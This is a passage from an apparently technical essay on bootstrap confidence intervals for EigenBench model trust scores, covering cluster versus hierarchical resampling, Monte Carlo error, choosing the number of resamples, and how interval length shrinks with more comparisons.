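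A 95% interval half the proper length covers the true value roughly two thirds of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found nearly the same coverage in a simulation of text classification. A classifier with a true success rate of 90% labelled about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people, with ρ close to 0.1. A standard 95% interval that treated the texts as independent covered the true rate about 65% of the time.

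### What the published intervals resample

Chang and colleagues do not state what unit their bootstrap resamples. In the captions of their rankings, they mention only the percentile method. In a separate test of how stable the scores are, they draw random subsets of individual comparisons. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that their bootstrap also resamples individual comparisons. Anyone who wants to reproduce the intervals would have to look for the unit in the public code.

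This makes the published intervals hard to interpret. They allow for the dependence between comparisons that share a scenario if they come from resampling whole scenarios, but if they come from resampling individual comparisons, they are too narrow by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which nobody has measured. ValueArena resamples single judgments, so its intervals are likely to be too narrow wherever several judgments share a scenario.

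### Which question each scheme answers

Every resampling scheme implies a kind of new study, because whatever the analyst redraws is what would be new in it. These are the main options for EigenBench:

| What the analyst redraws | Question the interval answers | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdicts | How much would the score change if every verdict had its own new scenario and answers? | Too short |
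| Verdicts in order-swapped pairs | The same, with each comparison made in both orders | Too short, but less so |
| Whole scenarios | How much would it change with new scenarios and the same group of judges? | Small with many scenarios |
| Scenarios, then judges within them | The same as for whole scenarios | Somewhat too long |
| Scenarios and judges, each from the full list | How much would it change with new scenarios and new judges? | Unreliable with few judges |

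A cluster bootstrap resamples whole scenarios. The analyst draws L scenarios with replacement from the L in the dataset and takes all the verdicts for each one. This matches the earlier definition of a trust score's true value, which assumes scenarios from the same source, the same judges and the same criteria. Verdicts within a scenario that share answers, reflections or a judge stay together, so the resamples preserve every form of dependence within the scenario without the analyst having to describe it.

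Evaluations of language models often use this scheme. *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with Earth-system data, resamples whole tasks because the steps an agent takes within one task are not independent. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's written reasoning can be cut without changing its answer. It collects three reasoning traces per problem and resamples the problems.

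Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) offer a closer parallel to trust scores in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*. They inserted words into questions and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word. Their measure is a correlation, which, like a trust score, is not a simple average. Several insertions share one question, and they resampled whole questions and took percentiles of the resulting correlations.

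When the data no longer allow a cluster bootstrap, a cautious substitute is to calculate the interval using the number of clusters as the sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) follows the rule to resample "the cluster and never the row", but for one set of results only the overall rate was left, from 670 generated answers to 52 prompts. The interval for that rate therefore uses a sample size of 52, which makes it about 3.6 times as wide as one based on 670. This width is right if all the answers to a prompt succeed or fail together, and too wide otherwise.

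### Are the judges fixed or a sample?

A cluster bootstrap over scenarios keeps the group of judges fixed, so the interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of judges. *PaintBench* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, likewise keeps its list of tasks fixed and explains that the interval shows how much the average would shift with different problems of the same kinds, but not with a different choice of tasks. Judges and criteria in EigenBench have the same role as those tasks because they are part of the definition of the score.

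Redrawing judges within each scenario can only pick from the judges already assigned to it, so it doesn't turn them into a sample of possible judges. When one judge gave all of a scenario's verdicts, this second draw changes nothing.

To treat judges as a sample, the analyst has to redraw them once for the whole dataset, alongside the scenarios. Statisticians call this a crossed design, because each judge scores many scenarios and several judges can score each scenario. Few studies resample both this way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) has results from 53 "runners" on shared cases. It redraws the runners and then the cases within each runner, and acknowledges that this is not a full crossed resample.

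A crossed bootstrap is awkward for EigenBench because the judges are also the models under evaluation. A resample without Grok 4 as a judge has no row for Grok 4 in the trust matrix, and the equation t = tT needs a row for every model. When an analyst draws five judges with replacement from five, only 3.8% of resamples contain all of them. The groups are also small, and because researchers choose the models by hand, it is unclear which population of judges they would represent.

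The question arises more naturally with human judges. Chang and colleagues checked their method against seven people, some of them co-authors and the others volunteers. Each judged about 50 scenarios, which gave about 400 verdicts per person and around 3,000 in total. Resampling scenarios would show how precisely the study measured those seven people's preferences, but a claim about people in general would still rest on a sample of seven, however many verdicts each gave.

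### Cluster and hierarchical bootstraps in simulations

The hierarchical bootstrap draws clusters with replacement, then draws observations with replacement from each selected cluster. This looks more thorough than a plain cluster bootstrap because it seems to allow for randomness at both levels. The job-search company Indeed tested the idea in a simulation published in July 2026.

The simulated language model sorted inputs into four categories and was right 70% of the time. Each dataset had 200 inputs, and in the main setting the model labelled every input five times. For each setting, Indeed generated 2,000 datasets, drew 5,000 resamples from each and checked how often the 95% interval contained the single-call accuracy of 70%.

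| Scheme | What it redraws | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Inputs, with only one run collected for each | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Single-draw | Inputs, then one of the five runs | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Cluster | Inputs with all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Hierarchical | Inputs, then five runs with replacement | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Mode-aggregate | Inputs, with the five runs reduced to the most frequent label | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

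The cluster bootstrap had the shortest intervals and almost exactly the right coverage, and it did equally well with 100 and 400 inputs. The single-draw interval is too long because it describes an estimate from one run per input, while the actual estimate averages five. The hierarchical interval is too long because the spread between input averages already includes noise from the five runs, and resampling the runs adds that noise again.

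Mode-aggregation fails for a different reason. If a model is right 70% of the time, the majority of three independent runs is right 78% of the time, so the interval is built around 78% instead of 70%. With three runs per input, the interval's coverage was already down to 6.7%. Merging the eight verdicts on a pair into one majority verdict would similarly remove the dependence between criteria in EigenBench data, but wherever the criteria disagree, it would exaggerate the judges' preferences and change what the trust scores mean.

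Anglin also tested both bootstraps and reached a partly different conclusion. With about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap came close to 95% coverage and the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide, as Indeed found. With about 30 texts from each of 20 people, the cluster bootstrap covered the true rate 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical one 94.7%. Both figures include a small correction that adds an invented person with one success and one failure. For clusters of this size, Anglin recommends the hierarchical bootstrap when no suitable formula is available.

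The number of clusters probably explains the disagreement. Under the usual small-sample theory for averages, a percentile interval based on 20 clusters is about 9% too short, because the variation between clusters is estimated only roughly. With 30 observations per cluster and a ρ of 0.1, the double counting makes the hierarchical interval about 11% too long. The two errors nearly cancel in Anglin's setting.

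With 1,000 scenarios, the small-sample error falls to about 0.2%, while the double counting stays the same. The cluster bootstrap is therefore the better choice for datasets the size of EigenBench's, although the hierarchical version's interval would be at most 22% too long with two judges per scenario. A pilot study with 20 scenarios is closer to Anglin's case, and a plain cluster bootstrap would make its interval too short.

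Neither simulation involved pairwise verdicts or a trust matrix. The main reason to resample whole scenarios is how EigenBench collects its data. The simulations support this choice by showing that the cluster bootstrap works when there are many clusters.

### Resampling scenarios in practice

Resampling by scenario changes only the first step of the bootstrap procedure. The analyst tallies the verdicts for each scenario separately. For each resample, the analyst multiplies each tally by the number of times that scenario was drawn, then adds the results to form the new dataset. The fit takes no longer than before. If some scenarios have more verdicts than others, the total number of comparisons varies slightly between resamples, as it would between new studies that drew their scenarios at random.

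Two adjustments may be necessary:

- If the dataset contains several versions of the same question, they belong in one cluster, since a model is likely to answer them in similar ways.
- If the scenarios come from several sources in fixed proportions, the analyst should redraw each source separately. The 37-model run combines r/AskReddit with AIRiskDilemmas, a set of moral dilemmas written by a language model. Separate draws keep the mix constant, much as *PaintBench* redraws problems within each task.

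The analyst can also measure the design effect instead of assuming it, by running the bootstrap once resampling single verdicts and once resampling whole scenarios. The squared ratio of the second interval's length to the first's estimates the design effect for that model's score. If the intervals are 14 and 24 Elo points long, the design effect is (24/14)² = 2.9, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.07 with 30 verdicts per scenario. This requires computing time but no further model calls.

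Estimating ρ separately for each model is worthwhile. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, ρ was estimated for the gain in accuracy when a model reasons step by step instead of answering directly. On the same mathematics questions, ρ was 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B. Published values of ρ from other tasks are therefore a poor guide to EigenBench, where the clusters also have a different structure. The estimate also helps with planning, because a high ρ means that new scenarios add more information than further verdicts on old ones.

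Dependence can also distort the choice of d, the number of dimensions in the fitted model, because d is chosen by how well the model predicts held-out comparisons. If one verdict on a pair of answers is in the training data and its order-swapped twin is in the held-out data, a model with many dimensions can score well by fitting the peculiarities of those answers. For text classifiers, Anglin similarly advises keeping all of a person's texts on the same side of the split. For EigenBench, this means holding out whole scenarios.

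## How many resamples are enough

After choosing what to redraw, the analyst has to decide how many times to redraw it. Two people who run the same code on the same data, with the same number of resamples B, still get slightly different interval endpoints if they use different random seeds. This difference is Monte Carlo error, and it adds to sampling error, the uncertainty from having only n comparisons. *Statistical Inference* (2016), a set of lecture notes, makes the same distinction and points out that increasing B can make Monte Carlo error as small as desired, whereas collecting more data is often impossible.

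More resamples make the endpoints more stable but don't move them closer to the truth. *RUBRIC* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, states formally that as B grows, the endpoints converge to the percentiles that an unlimited number of resamples would give. If the analyst resamples single verdicts when whole scenarios should be resampled, those percentiles are too close together, and 100,000 resamples produce a stable interval that is too short. *RUBRIC* also describes an extreme case in which five observations allow only 126 distinct resamples, so the coverage can miss the 95% target however large B is.

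### How far an endpoint moves between runs

Let q be the score below which 2.5% of resampled scores would fall if the number of resamples were unlimited. With B = 1,000 resamples, about 25 scores fall below q. This number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(Bp(1 − p)) = 4.9, where p = 0.025. The share of scores below q is therefore about 2.5%, with a Monte Carlo standard error of about half a percentage point.

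To turn this error in the share into an error in the score, the analyst divides by f(q), the density of the resampled scores at q. Where the scores are dense, a small step along the scale passes many of them, so the endpoint can't be far off. Where they are sparse, the same error in the share corresponds to a longer step. The standard deviation of the endpoint between runs is approximately

√(p(1 − p) / B) / f(q)

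If the resampled scores follow a normal distribution, their density at the 2.5th percentile is 0.058 per standard error of the score, and the formula reduces to 2.67/√B standard errors. The table gives the result for several values of B, with a hypothetical 16-point interval on the Elo scale as an example.

| B | Error of an endpoint, in standard errors of the score | Error of the length | Error of an endpoint of a 16-point interval |
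|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 9.5% | 1.1 points |
| 200 | 0.19 | 6.7% | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 3.0% | 0.3 points |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 2.1% | 0.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.0% | 0.1 points |

Ten times as many resamples reduce the Monte Carlo error by a factor of about three. For a given number of resamples, this error is a fixed fraction of the score's standard error, so the number of comparisons and the unit of resampling affect it only by changing that standard error.

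Real distributions are often skewed, which makes one endpoint less stable than the other. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives an example with 10,000 resamples of a mean. The 95% interval runs from 10.09 to 25.40, and the Monte Carlo errors of its endpoints are 0.066 and 0.141. For a normal distribution of the same width, the formula gives 0.104 for both, which is about the average of the two. The upper endpoint is less stable because the distribution has a longer tail on that side, so the resampled means are sparser around it.

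Monte Carlo error is small compared with sampling error. Even at B = 100, it increases the standard deviation of an endpoint across repeated studies by only about 3.5%. Hesterberg objects to a small B because the endpoints vary for a reason unrelated to the data, as if the analyst tossed a coin to choose between a 94% and a 96% interval. By the binomial formula, a B of about 500 produces that much variation.

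### When an endpoint decides the conclusion

A difference of 0.3 Elo points rarely matters to a reader who wants a rough idea of a model's score, but it can matter a great deal to one checking whether an interval for the difference between two models includes zero, because a small shift in an endpoint can reverse the answer.

Such questions also tend to need higher confidence levels. Ranking eight models involves comparing 28 pairs. For 95% confidence in all 28 differences at once, the usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by 28, which leaves about 0.09% in each tail. With B = 1,000, fewer than one resampled difference is expected beyond each end of the interval. If the resampled differences are normally distributed, it takes about 13,600 resamples to make these endpoints as stable, measured in standard errors, as those of a single 95% interval from 1,000 resamples.

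*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) shows how unstable such conclusions can be. The study also has 28 comparisons, and it used 100,000 resamples for each interval, but only about 89 resampled values lay beyond the relevant percentile. In one comparison the lower endpoint was 0.000014. When the researchers repeated the computation with ten new seeds fixed in advance, 8 of the 10 intervals included zero. In another comparison the original interval included zero, but 3 of the 10 new ones did not. The researchers kept the original intervals and did not describe either conclusion as numerically robust. More resamples would eventually show which side of zero each endpoint is on, but a result that depends on the fifth decimal place is weak evidence either way.

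*Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026) had the same problem with far fewer resamples. It first computed 98.75% and 99.375% intervals from 1,000 resamples, which left about six and three values, respectively, in the lower tail. It then repeated the computation with 20,000 resamples, but warned that more draws "do not create new market periods or independent training seeds".

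### EigenBench's stopping rule

In the September 2025 version of *EigenBench*, Chang and colleagues compute an interval from 100 resamples, then repeat the computation and average the results until the standard deviation of the mean interval falls below 0.01. This took about 50 repetitions (roughly 5,000 resamples) for datasets of 125 comparisons and about 5 repetitions (roughly 500 resamples) for datasets of 32,000.

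The idea is sound, since the computation continues until its own noise is small enough. The reported values of k are harder to explain. If an endpoint has a standard deviation of s between repetitions, the mean of k repetitions has a standard deviation of s/√k, so the rule stops at about

k = (s / 0.01)²

As n grew from 125 to 32,000 comparisons, k fell only about tenfold, which is less than expected. The Monte Carlo error s is proportional to the standard error of the score, which normally shrinks with the square root of n, so this 256-fold increase in n should reduce s 16-fold and k 256-fold. Starting from 50, k would drop to 0.2, and a single interval would be precise enough.

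The noise is also puzzlingly large. A k of 50 implies an s of 0.071, and a k of 5 implies 0.022. A fit in the same appendix implies interval lengths of 0.13 to 0.31 at n = 125 and 0.005 to 0.013 at n = 32,000. With 100 resamples, the Monte Carlo error of an endpoint is about 6.8% of the interval's length, so at n = 125 the rule should have stopped after at most 5 repetitions, or 9 if the tolerance applies to the length instead of the endpoints. At n = 32,000, the implied noise of 0.022 is larger than the whole interval, which ordinary resampling can't explain.

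These calculations assume that the tolerance refers to trust shares. Chang and colleagues don't name the scale, but it can't be Elo points, because a tolerance of 0.01 points for a 100-point interval would require more than 400,000 repetitions.

Several assumptions about the procedure might explain the reported values. The table shows the k each assumption implies for an endpoint. A k of 1 means that a single interval meets the tolerance, although the analyst needs at least two intervals to calculate a standard deviation.

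| Assumption | k at n = 125 | k at n = 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Chang and colleagues | about 50 | about 5 |
| Same comparisons in every repetition | 1 to 5 | 1 |
| Same comparisons, with a minimum of 5 repetitions | 5 | 5 |
| Tolerance of 1% of the interval's length | 46 | 46 |
| New comparisons in every repetition | 12 to 67 | 1 |
| New comparisons, with a minimum of 5 repetitions | 12 to 67 | 5 |

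A minimum of five repetitions would explain the value of k for the large datasets, but not the 50 for the small ones. A tolerance relative to the interval's length gives almost the right k at n = 125. However, the Monte Carlo error and the interval's length shrink in proportion as the dataset grows, so k would then be the same at every dataset size.

Optimiser noise, the variation between fits to the same data, could also keep k from falling. If every refit had the same amount of random noise regardless of n, k would level off once that noise exceeded the sampling error. But this noise would also widen the intervals. If it explained the k values of 50 and 5, the intervals could have shrunk only about threefold between the two dataset sizes, whereas the fit implies that they shrank about 25-fold. Noise shared by all the refits in one repetition, for example because they start from the same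 random vectors, would shift the whole interval without widening it. However, the shift would have to be larger than the interval itself at n = 32,000, which seems unlikely.

The remaining possibility is that each repetition draws a new set of n comparisons from a larger pool. The endpoints then vary with the data as well as with the resampling, and their standard deviation rises from 0.27 to about 1.04 standard errors of the score. The expected k at n = 125 is then between 12 and 67, which includes the reported 50. This assumption, combined with a minimum of about five repetitions, reproduces both values.

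The appendix doesn't confirm this reading. Chang and colleagues mention neither a minimum nor new comparisons for each repetition, so only their code could show whether the reading is correct. The later version of the paper offers some indirect support, because there they test the stability of the scores on pairs of random subsets that share no comparisons. That test uses 20 repetitions at every sample size instead of a stopping rule.

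If each repetition uses new comparisons, the average of the k intervals describes a typical interval for a dataset of size n, which is useful for studying how precision depends on n. It isn't an interval for one particular dataset, so for a leaderboard, every repetition has to resample the same comparisons.

An absolute tolerance also becomes less strict as the dataset grows, because the interval narrows. At n = 32,000, a tolerance of 0.01 is about as large as the interval itself. For GPT 4.1 in the eight-model kindness ranking, 0.01 corresponds to about 15 Elo points, while the gap to Kimi K2 is four points. Setting the tolerance as a fraction of the interval's length avoids this problem.

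### Many small bootstraps or one large one

Averaging k intervals from 100 resamples each requires 100 × k refits. Pooling all the scores from those refits and reading off the percentiles once gives endpoints with nearly the same random error, about 2.67/√(100 × k) standard errors of the score.

Pooling is more accurate, though, because percentiles of small batches are slightly biased. By default, Python's NumPy library places the 2.5th percentile of 100 values between the third and fourth lowest. For a normal distribution, that point is on average 1.87 standard errors below the center instead of 1.96. An average of such intervals is therefore about 4.5% too short, no matter how many repetitions it includes. Another common convention places the percentile between the second and third lowest values, which makes the interval about 4% too long. With 5,000 pooled scores, the bias under NumPy's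 convention is about 0.1%.

At k = 50, the bias of the averaged endpoint is 0.09 standard errors and its random error is 0.04. Most of the repetitions therefore reduce the random error when it is already smaller than the bias.

One advantage of separate batches is that the spread of their results measures the Monte Carlo error directly. An analyst can use the batches to check this error and still compute the interval from the pooled scores. With only five batches, the check is crude, because a standard deviation calculated from five values is uncertain by about 35%. A rule that stops resampling as soon as the estimated error drops below the tolerance also tends to stop when the estimate happens to be too low.

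All batches must be resampled from the same comparisons. If each batch had its own dataset, the pooled scores would include sampling error twice, once from the resampling and once from the differences between datasets, and the interval would be about 41% too wide.

### Other ways to choose B

Many researchers simply choose a round number. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether research ideas can be recovered from a paper's bibliography, uses 2,000 resamples and explains why. Textbooks usually regard about 1,000 as adequate for percentile intervals. A standard error needs far fewer, and *Statistical Inference* gives 200, based on a formula for the relative error of the estimate. For a normal distribution, that error is 1/√(2B), or 5% with B = 200 resamples.

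When refits take a lot of computation, the analyst can use a normal interval, which is the original score plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the resampled Elo scores. The Monte Carlo error of an endpoint is then 1.39/√B standard errors instead of 2.67/√B, so the normal interval needs only about 27% as many resamples as the percentile method for the same stability. *Adjusting for Selection Bias Due to Missing Eligibility Criteria* (2024) suggests normal intervals for the same reason in medical studies where the size of the data limits the number of refits. However, the formula makes the interval symmetric even when the scores are skewed.

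The 1/√(2B) formula agrees well with a check on real data. *Estimating Rail Commuter Preferences under Endogenous Crowding* (2026), a study of train choice in Tokyo, ran its bootstrap with three seeds, using 1,000 resamples each time. The formula, which assumes a normal distribution, gives a Monte Carlo error of 2.2% for each standard error, and the study estimated 2.5% for one of its parameters. With errors of this size, the largest and smallest standard errors from three runs should differ by about 4%. The actual difference was 4.9% for that parameter and ranged from 3.6% to 7.0% for the other three.

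Another common check is to compare the intervals at two values of B. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that use tools, increased the number of resamples for one group of intervals from 500 to 2,500. The intervals did not change, which the study took as a sign that 500 had been enough. A single comparison is weak evidence, however, because two runs can agree by chance, or because the longer run starts from the same seed and includes the shorter run's resamples.

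In other cases the check leads to a larger B. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) adds reflections about values to training documents and compares language models that saw them throughout pretraining with models that saw them only at the end. The main results on accuracy and risk use 2,000 resamples. The results on scale, which show how the difference between the two approaches changes with model size and training data, use 10,000 because the intervals at 2,000 depended on the seed.

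By the formula, this step reduces the Monte Carlo error of an endpoint from 0.06 to 0.03 standard errors. These fractions are the same for any statistic with a roughly normal distribution, but the error in percentage points grows with the standard error. This is a likely reason why only the results on scale needed more resamples. A change in a difference has a larger standard error in percentage points than a single rate does, so its Monte Carlo error is more likely to affect the published digits.

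In 2000, the econometricians Donald Andrews and Moshe Buchinsky published a more systematic, three-step method for choosing the number of resamples, B, in *Econometrica*. The analyst first decides how far, in percent, the result may deviate from what unlimited resamples would give, and with what probability it should stay within that limit. A formula based on the normal distribution then gives a provisional B. Finally, the analyst draws that many resamples, recalculates B using their observed distribution instead of the normal one, and draws more if the new B is larger.

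Suppose an analyst wants the distance from the score to an endpoint of a percentile interval to be off by no more than 10%, 95% of the time. The normal formula gives a B of about 710 resamples. Halving the tolerance to 5% raises B to about 2,850. It is worth recalculating B for a trust score because the shares of weak models have skewed distributions, and the normal formula can give too small a B for the longer side of the interval.

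Refitting takes especially long for biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees, because each resample requires a search for a new tree. In 2009, Pattengale and colleagues proposed criteria for deciding when to stop resampling. Their program repeatedly splits the resamples collected so far into two random halves and stops once the halves agree closely enough. The same idea works for trust scores. If an interval endpoint typically differs by 1 Elo point between halves, the Monte Carlo error of the full set is about half a point, because each half has only B/2 resamples and the difference includes the errors of both.

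*Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) uses a relative tolerance to set the number of resamples in a second bootstrap, which runs inside each resample of the first. The number had to be large enough that noise from the inner bootstrap moved either end of the interval by no more than 3% of the interval's width in about 90% of simulated datasets. The researchers chose it in a pilot study without looking at coverage or width, so they couldn't favour a number that produced attractive results.

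### A practical rule

For trust scores, a reasonable target is a Monte Carlo error of at most 1% of the interval's length at each end. Under a normal distribution, the error is 0.68/√B of the length, so this takes about 4,600 resamples, or 5,000 in round numbers. The endpoints of a 16-point interval would then have an error of about 0.15 Elo points, which is less than the rounding in EigenBench's published scores. The analyst can proceed as follows:

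1. Choose a seed and compute the percentile intervals from 5,000 resamples of the same dataset, keeping the scores from every resample.
2. Estimate the Monte Carlo error with Hesterberg's method. Draw 5,000 values with replacement from one model's stored scores, take the two percentiles again, and repeat this a few hundred times. The standard deviation of each percentile is its Monte Carlo error.
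3. If the error is above 1% of the interval's length for any model, multiply B by the square of the ratio. An error of 1.5% calls for 2.25 times as many resamples, or 11,250.
4. Apply the same test to the differences between models. If an endpoint lies within two Monte Carlo errors of zero, add resamples, and if it stays there, describe the result as borderline.
5. Repeat the whole bootstrap with a different seed.

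Step 2 takes very little time because it involves no refits, but it needs a reasonable number of stored scores. With B = 100, only two or three values lie beyond each endpoint, so redrawing the stored scores gives a poor estimate of the error.

In step 5, the two versions of an endpoint should differ by less than 2.8 Monte Carlo errors about 95% of the time. If many endpoints differ by more, something other than the number of resamples is changing between runs, probably optimiser noise.

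Computing time depends mainly on the number of models in the group. With five models, each refit uses only 150 counts, so 5,000 refits are usually practical. With 37 models, an analyst may have to settle for 1,000 refits and use the plus-or-minus formula on the Elo scale, which gives an interval about as stable as a percentile interval from 3,700 resamples. The percentile interval from the same 1,000 scores is still worth computing, because if its ends lie at clearly different distances from the original score, the symmetric formula is a poor fit and the analyst should run more refits.

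## How the interval narrows as comparisons are added

Adding comparisons reduces sampling error, but adding resamples does not. In theory, the interval's length is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Chang and colleagues measured the decline twice, and both times it was slightly steeper than this. The true error also depends on how many scenarios the comparisons come from, which n doesn't include.

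### From an error in the trust matrix to an error in the scores

The standard error of a simple proportion is proportional to 1/√n. A trust score solves t = tT, so deriving its standard error starts with how an error in T changes t.

Suppose the estimated matrix is T + dT and its scores are t + dt. The rows of both matrices sum to 1, so every row of dT sums to 0, and so do the entries of dt. Inserting the estimated values into the equation and subtracting t = tT leaves

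dt = t dT + dt T + dt dT

The last term multiplies two small errors, so dropping it changes little. Moving dt T to the left side gives dt (I − T) ≈ t dT, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix I − T has no inverse, but it gains one when the analyst adds 1t, a matrix whose rows all equal t. The addition is harmless because dt times 1t is zero whenever the entries of dt sum to 0. The result is

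dt ≈ t dT Z, with Z = (I − T + 1t)⁻¹

The product t dT weights the error in each judge's row by that judge's score. Z adds the feedback through the judges' weights.

In the three-model example, suppose 0.05 of the trust in judge A's row moves from A to B. A's score is 0.444, so the direct effect on it is −0.444 × 0.05 = −0.0222. In this matrix, each round of reweighting adds a tenth of the previous effect, so the total is the direct effect multiplied by 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1.111, or −0.0247. Solving t = tT again with the new row gives −0.0234, so the approximation is off by 0.0013. If the change in the row is ten times smaller, the error is about a hundred times smaller, at 0.000014. Freezing the judges' weights leaves out the factor of 1.111, which is why it made the interval for A about a tenth too short.

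The size of dT depends on the fitted ratings and tie parameters. In large samples, maximum likelihood estimates have errors of order 1/√n. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (2021) proves the matching central limit theorem for the basic model without ties, in which every competitor has a single strength. T is a smooth function of the ratings and tie parameters, t is a smooth function of T, and the Elo score is a smooth function of t. Each step therefore multiplies a small error by a roughly constant factor, and the interval's length is about C/√n for some constant C.

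The worked example follows this rule closely. With 100 picks in judge A's row, the interval for A was 0.100 wide, or 39 Elo points. With 400 picks it was 0.050 wide, or 19 points, and with 1,600 picks it was 0.024 wide, or 9 points.

### What determines the constant

The rate of 1/√n is the same for every group of models, but the constant C is not. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (Thiede, Van Koten and Weare, 2014) gives an exact formula for the effect of each matrix entry on the scores. In the earlier picture of models taking turns as judge, suppose A hands the role to B slightly more often instead of keeping it. A's score then falls by the size of the change, times A's score squared, times the average number of turns until the role returns from B to A. In the example, B and C each hand the role to A with probability 0.4, so the return takes 2.5 turns on average.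 The formula gives a fall of 0.05 × 0.444² × 2.5 = 0.0247, as before.

Errors therefore matter most in groups where the role rarely passes between camps. If two models each put 0.99 of their trust in themselves and 0.01 in the other, both have scores of 0.5. An error that moves 0.005 of the first model's trust to the second lowers the first model's score to 0.4. If each model split its trust equally between the two, the same error would lower the score by only 0.0025. In the divided group, the interval shrinks as 1/√n only once there are enough comparisons to make the errors small relative to the 0.01 of trust that each model puts in the other.

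Simulations of a related method confirm the rate. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) computes scores as the solution of t = tT, where the matrix T is built directly from win rates, without a fitted model. The researchers simulated 400 competitors whose strengths differed by up to about a factor of ten, and averaged the error over 20 datasets for each setting. With k comparisons per pair, the error fell as 1/√k and was about as small as that of maximum likelihood.

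Two older methods behaved differently in the same simulations. One, the Borda count, ranks competitors by the share of comparisons they win. Its error levelled off above zero because each competitor had met only some of the others, and a high win rate can come from facing weak opponents. A bootstrap interval for the Borda count would still have kept shrinking, because it measures how much the win rates vary, not how far they are from the true strengths.

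### Interval lengths for five models

In the September 2025 version of *EigenBench*, Chang and colleagues computed bootstrap intervals for five models from datasets of 125 to 32,000 comparisons. They fitted the interval lengths with the formula C_i n^α, where n is the number of comparisons, C_i is a separate constant for each model, and α is an exponent shared by all five. The fitted exponent was −0.5751, and the fit explained about 96% of the variation (R² = 0.9643).

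The constants were published without model names. They are matched to models here on the assumption that they follow the order in which Chang and colleagues list the same five models elsewhere. The trust shares come from a five-model ranking on universal kindness, and the last two columns are calculated from the constants and the shares.

| Assumed model | C_i | Length at n = 125 | Length at n = 32,000 | Trust share | C_i ÷ share | Elo length at n = 32,000 |
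|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.19 | 0.261 | 0.0107 | 0.238 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT 4.1 | 3.13 | 0.195 | 0.0080 | 0.176 | 17.8 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.97 | 0.310 | 0.0128 | 0.294 | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| Grok 4 | 3.30 | 0.205 | 0.0085 | 0.166 | 19.8 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 2.08 | 0.130 | 0.0053 | 0.125 | 16.6 | 7.4 |

The constants are nearly proportional to the trust shares. This supports the assumed order without proving it, and suggests that the lengths are on the trust scale. If the order is right, the strongest model's interval is more than twice as long as the weakest model's in trust shares, but all five intervals are about equally long in Elo points. At n = 125, an interval is about as long as the share itself, or roughly 200 Elo points long.

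The fitted exponent is 0.075 below the −0.5 of the 1/√n rule, so between 125 and 32,000 comparisons the fitted lengths fall by a factor of 24 instead of 16. If the sizes doubled at each step, the five models supplied 45 lengths across nine sizes, and an R² of 0.9643 on logarithmic axes would mean that individual lengths scatter by about 20% around their fitted lines. If the points were also independent, the exponent would have a standard error of about 0.02, and scatter alone would be unlikely to explain the gap.

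The difference matters mainly for extrapolation. From 32,000 to 320,000 comparisons, the interval would shrink 3.8-fold with an exponent of −0.5751 and 3.2-fold with −0.5. Because the theory describes large samples, −0.5 is the safer choice beyond the measured range.

### Differences between separate subsets

The conference version of *EigenBench* replaces this experiment with a test of how stable the scores are. Chang and colleagues took the run with 37 models and 140,000 comparisons, drew two random subsets of s comparisons with no comparison in common, and fitted each subset separately. They repeated this 20 times for every value of s. The mean difference between the two sets of scores followed

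10.758 s^(−0.528)

with an R² of 0.9872. This exponent is closer to −0.5. It implies that halving the difference takes 3.7 times as many comparisons, compared with 3.3 times for the September exponent and 4 times in theory.

The result measures instability, which is related to interval length but not the same. Both subsets' scores contain error, so they typically differ by more than the typical error of one score. If the errors are normal and independent, and each score has standard deviation σ, the difference between the two scores has standard deviation σ√2 and an average absolute size of 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. A 95% interval is 3.92σ long, which is about 3.5 times the average absolute difference for one model.

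The published formula's values only make sense as the total difference across all 37 models. With s = 70,000 it gives 0.030, which is more than the average model's entire trust share of 0.027. Dividing by 37 gives the average difference per model, and multiplying that by 3.5 gives the interval length. The table converts this length to Elo points for a model with an average trust share.

| Comparisons | Total difference in trust shares | Average per model | Approximate interval length |
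|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.0022 | 50 Elo points |
| 35,000 | 0.043 | 0.0012 | 26 Elo points |
| 70,000 | 0.030 | 0.0008 | 18 Elo points |
| 140,000 | 0.021 | 0.0006 | 12 Elo points |

The last row extrapolates, because two separate subsets of 140,000 comparisons can contain at most 70,000 each.

At similar dataset sizes, the intervals for 37 models are about three times as wide as those for five, mostly because the comparisons are spread over more models. Each comparison involves two answers, so 32,000 comparisons among five models give each model 12,800 appearances, while 35,000 among 37 models give each about 1,900. By the 1/√n rule, this difference alone would widen an interval from 8 to about 21 points, compared with 26 in the table. The number of comparisons per model is therefore a better guide to precision than the total.

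### What bends the line

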